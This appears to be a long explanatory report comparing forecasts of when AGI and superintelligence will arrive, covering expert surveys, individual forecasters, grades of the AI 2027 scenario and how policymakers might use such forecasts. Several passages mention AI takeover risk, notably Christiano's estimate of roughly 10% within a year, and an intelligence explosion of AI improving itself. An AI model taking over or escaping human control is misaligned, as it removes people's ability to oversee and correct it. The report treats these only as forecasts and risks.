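The panel expected much faster progress in programming. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median superforecaster said 2028. So the typical expert expects about 20 years between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that outperforms professionals in all office work. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could make most of that progress in a year or two.

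The panellists also rated AI's importance by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, and another 35% that it would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans. The second figure is well above the 20% chance they gave AGI by 2039, so some of them must think that AI can transform the world without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, or before most of the panel agrees that it has.

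According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which is long enough to form a considered opinion but not to build a model. Most superforecasters qualified through their results in geopolitical forecasting. Research has found that their accuracy on geopolitical questions persists for years, but geopolitical events usually move at a familiar speed, and that skill may help them less with a process that could accelerate.

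Small changes in wording can also have enormous effects. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the same institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered with odds after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Wording probably matters less for questions about dates, but it still moved the median by decades in the 2023 survey of AI academics.

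Older forecasts are mainly useful as history. 80,000 Hours cites a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under Metaculus's definition, which includes robotics. They finished forecasting a month before ChatGPT came out. The 2026 superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047, though under a different definition. Metaculus lets anyone forecast, and 80,000 Hours suspects the people who answer its AGI questions are unusually interested in AI.

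### Individual forecasters since November 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback, has given one of the most aggressive forecasts. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling it. This is a higher bar than AGI, so his chance of AGI within a year should be at least as large.

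Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks AI companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now".

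Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. About three months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly come in 2027. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI.

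Patel's main new argument answers an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this weakness matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures, whereas AI companies want any method that makes models smarter or cheaper to train, even if nobody knows why it works. A system that kept combining existing ideas would therefore be more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians.

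For example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, two years earlier. By then, researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to handle long sequences. But this argument relies on hindsight, because in 2015 researchers had many ideas to combine and nobody knew which combination would matter. Choosing well takes research taste, and tests still show that current models are weak at this.

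In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, because models lack basic learning abilities. His forecast depends on automated researchers fixing that deficiency.

Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, though he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because METR mostly confirmed what the companies were already saying in public. Amodei's February interview supports this argument. He estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall work by 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months before. If the speed-up had grown by the same factor of three to four over the next six months, it would have reached 45–80% by August. In November,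 the AI Futures Project estimated a speed-up of 70% from METR's report.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical than these forecasters. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself through many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He thinks current weaknesses, such as how much data models need, would disappear quickly once AI research was fully automated. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies that much confidence in the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

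Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, an online games shop, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions are useful because most people could check them. They also show that he expects rapid progress even without an intelligence explosion. Both men thought their probabilities were close enough that society needs a serious plan in either case.

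Naam and Lambert are more sceptical of an explosion than Kokotajlo is, but both wrote before METR's report. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert accepts that thousands of agents now do fairly productive work inside AI companies. He says the step from there to human extinction "feels very religious", and recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast.

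### Why the dates are decades apart

| Forecaster and date | What would have to exist | Forecast | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026 | Country of geniuses in a datacenter | 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | About 50%, or slightly less |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | System with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years | Not stated; only the start of his range falls in 2028 |
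| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Not stated; the target is not AGI |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI that is on sale, affordable and widely recognised | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Far below 20% |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Not stated, but probably low |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | At least 35–65% |
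| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | At least one in three |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Not stated |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | He would be surprised if nothing close existed |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 50% |
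| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion; full automation | 10–20% within three years; median 2040 | 20% or less for the explosion |

Lifland and colleagues, like Christiano, assumed in their forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow development. The leaders and individual forecasters in the table mostly relied on personal judgment, though Lifland and colleagues also used models.

Different definitions explain some of the gap. If it took five years for a system to become as affordable, available and widely recognised as the expert panel's definition requires, the panel's median for the underlying capability would be 2045 instead of 2050, which is still 17 years after 2028. Different definitions can also hide disagreement. Christiano and Patel both use the word "superintelligence", but Christiano means something considerably stronger by it.

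Survey dates also matter because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment. Some forecasts went out of date even faster. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3.1 hours.

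A new survey would probably give earlier dates, but perhaps not far earlier ones. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. A panel whose views change this slowly is unlikely to bring its median date forward by 20 years in one survey.

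Much of the remaining disagreement is about takeoff, where small differences can move a forecaster's median date for AGI by many years. Suppose an intelligence explosion has some chance of producing AGI by the end of 2028, and that otherwise AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2029 to 2060.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Median date |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2043 |
| 20% | 2040 |
| 40% | 2034 |
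| 55% | 2028 or earlier |

These numbers are invented, but they show how Kokotajlo and Erdil can give probabilities that differ by a factor of about three and still have medians more than a decade apart. Medians therefore make people seem to disagree more than they do. For a policymaker who cares about the next two years, the probability by the end of 2028 is more useful than the median.

Company leaders are worth listening to because they see models and research results months before anyone else. Amodei also described his company's speed-up well before METR measured it. But insiders disagree with each other. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and his median for full automation is more than ten years later than the end of Hassabis's range. "Full automation" may mean more than AGI, especially if it includes physical work, but the difference still suggests that inside information doesn't settle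 the question.

The choice of respondents biases these forecasts in both directions. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company or spend time forecasting AGI. Lambert thinks the competitive culture of the leading companies and of San Francisco's AI scene "amplifies any AI concern", so many people there may be repeating an opinion rather than reaching it independently. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader, which protects it from this groupthink, but many of its members probably follow the newest models less closely. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* reports that most experts on the panel did not expect superintelligence by the end of the decade. They predicted that AI would assist with about 18% of American working hours by 2030.

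Company leaders also have a commercial interest in predicting early dates, because a company that seems close to AGI can attract investors and staff more easily. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) notes that some of Anthropic's charts of its own acceleration come from presentations to investors. But predicting an early date can also hurt a company, since it gives governments a reason to intervene. Amodei's caution about buying chips suggests that he doesn't want his company to depend on his forecast. Christiano's statement is harder to explain by commercial interest, because he is asking companies, including the one whose board he sits on, to stop some of their most valuable work.

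Forecasters have reputations to protect. Kokotajlo is best known for a scenario named after 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor for a newsletter called AI as Normal Technology, so each side would gain if events matched its best-known position. In 2025, though, Kokotajlo moved his dates later when his group's new model produced later estimates, which is some evidence that he isn't simply defending the title. The panellists have little reason to work hard on their dates, because if AGI is decades away, they will wait decades to learn whether they were right.

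Commercial interest doesn't seem to have made company leaders the worst forecasters so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

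## How accurate earlier forecasts have been

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and revenue. Forecasts of how governments and the public would respond to AI have been less accurate. *AI 2027* described somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it was still closer than most forecasts. These results do not directly test its forecast of a takeoff.

### How the AI 2027 authors measure pace

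*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means that events are keeping up with the story, and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company's value reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the pace on this simple measure is two divided by six, or 33%.

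The same arithmetic can shift the dates of the scenario's takeoff, which lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start after 21/0.65 = 32 months and end after 33/0.65 = 51 months.

| Grade | Pace | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story itself | 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
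| February 2026 | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| July 2026 | About 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| August 2026, low end | 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| August 2026, high end | 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The range in the August grade is wide enough that superintelligence could arrive before or after the end of 2028. These dates also assume that the pace stays constant during the takeoff, which no grade of 2025 or 2026 can show. In February the authors expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and allowing for this moved their 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

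The overall figures combine very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level reached five months later in AI 2027. That comparison covers only one quantity, so it doesn't mean events as a whole were ahead of the scenario.

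In February, the closely related measure of research uplift had scored only 17%. Replying to a critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts, the forecasters said the score was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. When they published their forecast, METR had not yet released its experiment showing that AI slowed developers down.

Suppose a forecast put uplift at 1.3 in April 2025 and predicted 1.5 by December, but the true figures turned out to be 1.1 and 1.3. Uplift rose by 0.2, as predicted, yet its measured pace is zero because the true December figure is the same as the original April estimate. The low score in February was therefore weak evidence that AI's contribution to research was growing slowly.

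### What AI 2027 got wrong

The August review by Lifland and colleagues found that the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 was very accurate, but that its account of mid-2026 was much less so. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and gives them priority for chips. The reviewers thought they would probably have heard if that had happened. The scenario was roughly right about how far China trails the leading American models, with a gap of about four months on Epoch AI's index compared with six in the scenario.

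In AI 2027, OpenBrain also improves its security enough to withstand criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The team decided that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached that level because they weren't yet secure against AI agents. The two companies might rate higher if only the protection of model weights counted.

The largest error in AI 2027 was its prediction that the public would become much more concerned about AI. The survey its authors had chosen to measure this showed no change. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but using a different measure chosen after seeing the result would not be a test of the original prediction.

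The error about China matters because the race in the story depends on a Chinese national project close behind OpenBrain. Competition among American companies could create the same pressure, but the story would need a different explanation for it.

### Authors as their own examiners

The AI Futures Project has an obvious interest in a high grade, and the method gives it many choices. In February, it averaged the results by category, which produced a lower figure than the 15 individual predictions would have (a mean of 75%, or a median of 84%). It considered averaging the individual predictions a worse measure because seven of them were about computing power. It also published a spreadsheet of its predictions and results, so others can repeat the calculation.

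The August review also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 because they were old. This removed the bad miss on SWE-bench and probably helped the forecasters, so some of the increase from 65% to 70–90% may come from grading a different set of predictions.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, was more generous. It found that events were about one month behind the story, and that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September. Given the SWE-bench result, that assessment is too generous. A one-month delay so soon after publication also implies longer delays later. If a milestone due four months after publication takes five, progress is at 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a milestone due at the start of 2027 would arrive more than five months late.

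Naam reaches a much harsher verdict using data from inside companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI 2027's task lengths are 111 times as long as those OpenAI has measured and 114 times as long as Google's. Yet when the AI 2027 team graded the scenario in February, the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model. The scenario forecast progress on METR's tasks well, but those tasks are much tidier than the work inside companies.

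*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside review of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, checked 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous and seven wrong, which is an impressive record for a scenario written before ChatGPT. As one would expect, the predictions were less accurate for later years, with one of the nine for 2022 wrong, compared with five of the 16 for 2024.

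### Who came closest over 18 months

In October 2026, Todd compared his own forecasts with those of several groups. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so for some questions he could compare his answers directly with those of experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reaches $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July |
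| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most of the panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April |
| Todd | 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
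| AI 2027 | Leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Company leaders | Various events "in six months" | Mostly took 6 to 18 months |

Overall, Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and that the other groups had expected slower progress than occurred, especially superforecasters and the public. Measured in years, the researchers' error about mathematics was by far the largest. Even Todd, who took AGI by 2030 seriously, had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

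He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected scores to rise at a steady number of points, but on many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A test can therefore look nearly impossible for a long time before scores suddenly climb.

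The comparison is weaker than the number of rows suggests, because several rows can reflect the same mistake. If progress speeds up in general, a forecaster who expected the old trend will be wrong about revenue, mathematics and programming. The table is also full of measures on which AI did especially well. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

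Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated progress. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for the year-end SWE-bench Verified score was 88%, but the actual score was 81%. The same people underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much just because they overestimated some benchmark scores.

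An older survey gives another reason not to correct every expert forecast in the same direction. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) checked AI experts' forecasts about narrow tasks. The experts had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the result, was 0.19. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The experts' later forecasts were too slow, but making every 2016 forecast 1.5 times sooner would have worsened the score to 0.27.

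Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI sceptic, counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct (Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*). Several predicted what AI would still fail to do, and such predictions tend to come true over a single year even if progress is fast. They have been riskier in 2026. Todd recalls that Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", though it anticipated the mathematical breakthroughs. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster was 80% confident that no general-purpose model would play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, but in June one finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

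### Amodei's claims

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that the 90% forecast had not come true by September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts it as a miss. That is correct if "code" means all code written anywhere, and by that definition the one-year forecast almost certainly failed in March 2026 too.

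Amodei later narrowed the claim to code at Anthropic. The eightfold rise in code per engineer there supports this narrower claim. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, AI wrote seven-eighths of the total, or 88%. They probably wrote less by hand, which would make AI's share higher, so the narrower claim was probably about right by mid-2026. The rise doesn't show that the claim was right by September 2025, and Amodei did not originally limit it to one company.

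Even a correct forecast of this kind can mislead readers. GitHub developers with all three kinds of AI tool produced 17 times as much code, which by the same arithmetic means that AI wrote about 94% of it, but their releases rose by only 30%. Someone who took "90% of code" to mean "90% of a programmer's job" would have expected releases to rise far more.

Amodei also said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and might raise unemployment to 10–20%. That deadline is years away, and Todd sees no large effect on employment so far. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) cites a 35% fall in entry-level job postings over 18 months, but a fall in postings can have many causes. The scorecard also suggests that executives use such predictions to justify layoffs. If so, the forecast could contribute to layoffs that would then seem to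 confirm it.

His company's most important prediction, that powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, is still open under Redwood Research's proposed test. The best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees in November 2026, so they would have to improve extraordinarily fast over the next few months for the prediction to come true.

AI Forecast Ledger rates leaders' predictions as much less accurate than Todd does. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The Ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme. It also scores predictions by whether they came true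 by the deadline, while Todd measures how late they were. If a leader predicts something within six months and it takes twelve, the Ledger records a miss and Todd records a small error.

Todd's question is more useful for AGI. If events usually take one to three times as long as leaders predict, something promised in one year would arrive in one to three years, which is close to what Amodei now says about his own forecast. But that range comes from short-term claims about products and abilities, and nobody knows whether it holds for AGI.

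### A prediction nobody can score

Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, has published the annual State of AI Report since 2018. Each edition makes predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024, the report graded 31 as right, eight as partly right and 20 as wrong. It did best on industry, with 75% right, and worst on geopolitics and investment, with 38% each. AI 2027 and the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, are similarly weak on politics. According to an outside review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), the essay's clearest error was its forecast that open models would fade, which matters for its argument about geopolitics.

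Of the ten predictions in the 2025 edition, the report graded two right, five partly right and three wrong. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis, explains that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them to count as right. For example, opposition to American data centres became a campaign issue, but the prediction also required an effect on the 2026 election results, so it counted as partly right.

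The prediction about shopping by AI agents failed, although agents had begun to buy things. It required agents to account for 5% of online sales at a large retailer and advertising for agents to reach $5 billion, and neither happened. Lee considers this miss the most useful of the ten because it shows that agent shopping exists but is still small.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes nine predictions. Eight describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard adopting a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, or the theft of a closed model's complete weights in an AI-led cyberattack. A company might keep such a theft secret, but the prediction would still be clearly true or false. The ninth prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition.

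At the end of 2027, a grader using OpenAI's definition could count the prediction as right, while one using the expert panel's could count it as wrong. Lee allows that the prediction may have been meant more to mark an anniversary than to measure anything, and that leaving the term undefined could even be honest, since choosing a definition largely decides the answer. But a forecast can't earn trust if no outcome could prove it wrong. Scoring this one would have required a list of tasks, a success rate, a cost limit and someone to judge the result.

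### Why a good record says little about takeoff

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of takeoff before the end of 2028, and AI revenue then turns out as high as AI 2027 predicted. If the reader thinks revenue that high had a 60% chance in a world heading for takeoff and a 50% chance otherwise, their estimate of takeoff should rise only to 34%. The increase is small because a company that sells many coding assistants would have high revenue in either world.

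Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research should matter more. If such evidence had a 60% chance of appearing in a world heading for takeoff and a 20% chance otherwise, the same reader should move from 30% to 56%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why METR's assessment changed so many forecasts when years of accurate benchmark predictions had not.

Benchmark forecasts are also limited because, as Epoch AI notes, people can agree about future scores and still disagree about AGI if they differ on how much the scores matter. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize, so an accurate forecast of FrontierMath scores in 2026 wouldn't settle which of them is right about AGI.

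Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research bear most directly on takeoff, and they have been poor, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. AI 2027 overestimated the speedup in early 2025, and if METR's central estimate is right, its model of August 2026 greatly underestimated it. Such large errors in both directions are a reason to distrust precise dates from any corrected version.

In August, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had distrusted the original 2025 model. It had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030, which he thought looked more accurate. By November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced system, in 2027. If that forecast is correct, both earlier dates for the superhuman coder were too late.

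## How to use a scenario forecast in policy and research

A scenario can help a planner even if its dates are wrong. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, began writing out how a nuclear war might start and what could follow. He wanted officials to consider what they would do if deterrence failed, even if they thought that unlikely. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell wrote several scenarios for the oil market. In one, exporting countries held back supply and the price jumped. When that happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond.

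Shell's planners offered several stories so that managers wouldn't prepare for only one, whereas *AI 2027* offers one story with two endings. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to give people something specific to dispute, and to help those who agreed with it decide what to work on. They added the second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more certain than they were. A planner who uses *AI 2027* should still consider other stories alongside it, such as one in which AI automates research but takes years to master other work, or one in which money runs short in 2028.

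### Why detail persuades

Lifland also said that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. It can feel more probable than it is, too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

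In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 similarly explains why the race with China is close. Suppose the story contains ten such details, each with an independent 50% chance of coming true even if the broad course of events is right. The chance that all ten come true is then about 0.1%. This doesn't make the broad course less likely, because other stories, such as a race among American companies, lead to the same outcome.

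Critics can make the opposite mistake by splitting a forecast into too many steps. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening, and a critic can push the result as low as they like by adding more. But the steps are often related, so if the first seven have happened, the last three are probably more likely than they first seemed. It is safer to use a few large steps and estimate each one assuming the earlier ones have happened.

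### A chain of three links

Three probabilities are enough to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The first is the chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists by then. The second is the chance that, if an SAR exists by then, so does AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks (TED-AI). The third is the chance that nobody deliberately slows development. The numbers below are invented, but they cover much of the range of opinion among forecasters.

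| Forecaster | SAR by end of 2028 | TED-AI by then, given SAR | No deliberate slowdown | TED-AI by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 30% | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Undecided | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |
| Expects a fast takeoff | 85% | 80% | 80% | 54% |

The last link is necessary because forecasts such as those of Lifland and colleagues leave out deliberate slowdowns. For simplicity, the chain assumes any such slowdown would delay TED-AI beyond 2028.

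The highest result is about 11 times the lowest. Those two forecasters differ by a factor of 2.8 on the first link and a factor of 4 on the second, so the second contributes more to the gap. If the doubtful forecaster raised only the first link, the chance of an SAR, to 85%, their result would be 14%. Raising only the second link to 80% would make it 19%. METR's assessment of Anthropic was mostly evidence about the first link, so someone could accept all of it and still think AGI by 2028 is unlikely.

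The chance of a slowdown is the same in every row, so it explains none of the difference. Perhaps it should vary, because very fast progress might frighten governments into acting. If the third forecaster put the chance of a slowdown at 50%, their result would fall from 54% to 34%.

It is also the only link that governments can decide for themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that officials underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't tell them what their own choices would change. It recommends conditional questions, such as how a particular law or investment would change when AGI arrives. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked it.

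### The "delay" of January 2026

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had postponed its forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project published a correction that named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and discussed one in the Washington Post.

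Some of the articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Most compared the team's old mode with the output of its new model at median settings. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Four of the papers treated the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, but it used Lifland's settings.

| Forecaster | Median for AGI in April 2025 | Median for AGI in January 2026 |
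|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | About January 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their dates later, so the papers were right to report a delay. But a reader who compared Kokotajlo's old mode of 2027 with Lifland's new median would see a delay of seven or eight years, when neither forecaster had moved his date by more than four. The team accepted that the mistake was easy to make because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings.

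The change looks smaller beside Kokotajlo's earlier revisions. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of 2020 and 2027 from December 2022. By November 2026, ten months after the headlines, all the group's forecasters thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. An official who had cancelled preparations in January would have had to restart them in the autumn.

Sarma and colleagues say the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 has limited practical importance. That is true when deciding whether to prepare at all, but much less true for a law that takes two years to pass, which would be in force well before 2030 but too late for 2027.

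### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts may affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chip makers then planned their research to keep up with it, because any company that didn't would fall behind its rivals. Gordon Moore described it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

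A company that expects its rivals to automate AI research in 2027 has a similar reason to hurry. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If warnings like it persuaded the government to slow development, 2028 could pass without AGI, and the forecast would look wrong even if it had been sound. Nobody can measure how strong either effect has been, which is another reason for forecasters to say what they assume about policy.

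The AI Futures Project has also written a scenario that it hopes will change events. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the plan as a slowdown that both countries can verify, radical transparency, and broad access to AI. Even with the slowdown, the economy could double in size every year.

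As a recommendation, Plan A would be bad if it failed when governments tried it, or if they had no realistic way to reach agreement, but not simply because they ignored it. One reader commented under the announcement that the plan seems to assume political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, and objected that it leaves out an obvious alternative, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. According to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

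Plan A still predicts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no slowdown. In November the same group gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If that estimate is right, an agreement reached in 2028 could be too late, and the plan would need to start earlier.

### What is worth doing at 5%, and what only at 50%

A measure that helps only if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 is worth taking if its benefit in that case, multiplied by the probability of that case, exceeds its cost. At a probability of 5%, the benefit has to be about 20 times the cost. At 24% it has to be about four times the cost, and at 54% about twice. Hiring a few dozen engineers to test AI models for the government could easily be worthwhile at 5%. A costly restriction on the whole industry would be worthwhile only if the probability were much higher or the harm it prevented were very large.

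Sarma and colleagues write that if governments act too late, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. They add that if governments act too early, small companies may struggle with rules that large ones can afford, and restrictions may hold back open models and useful defences. The harms of acting late are easier to picture, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The RAND team also warns that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a fast takeoff in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

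| Measure | When to act | Result if AGI is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff who can test the strongest models | Now | They can still test ordinary AI products |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Now | Companies lose some secrecy and staff time |
| Unemployment support that can expand quickly | Build it now, expand it when job losses appear | It helps in ordinary recessions |
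| Extra security for a dangerous ability | When tests first show the ability, before release | Companies pay little until then |
| Large cuts in computing power for AI research | When short timelines look likely | The public waits longer for useful AI |

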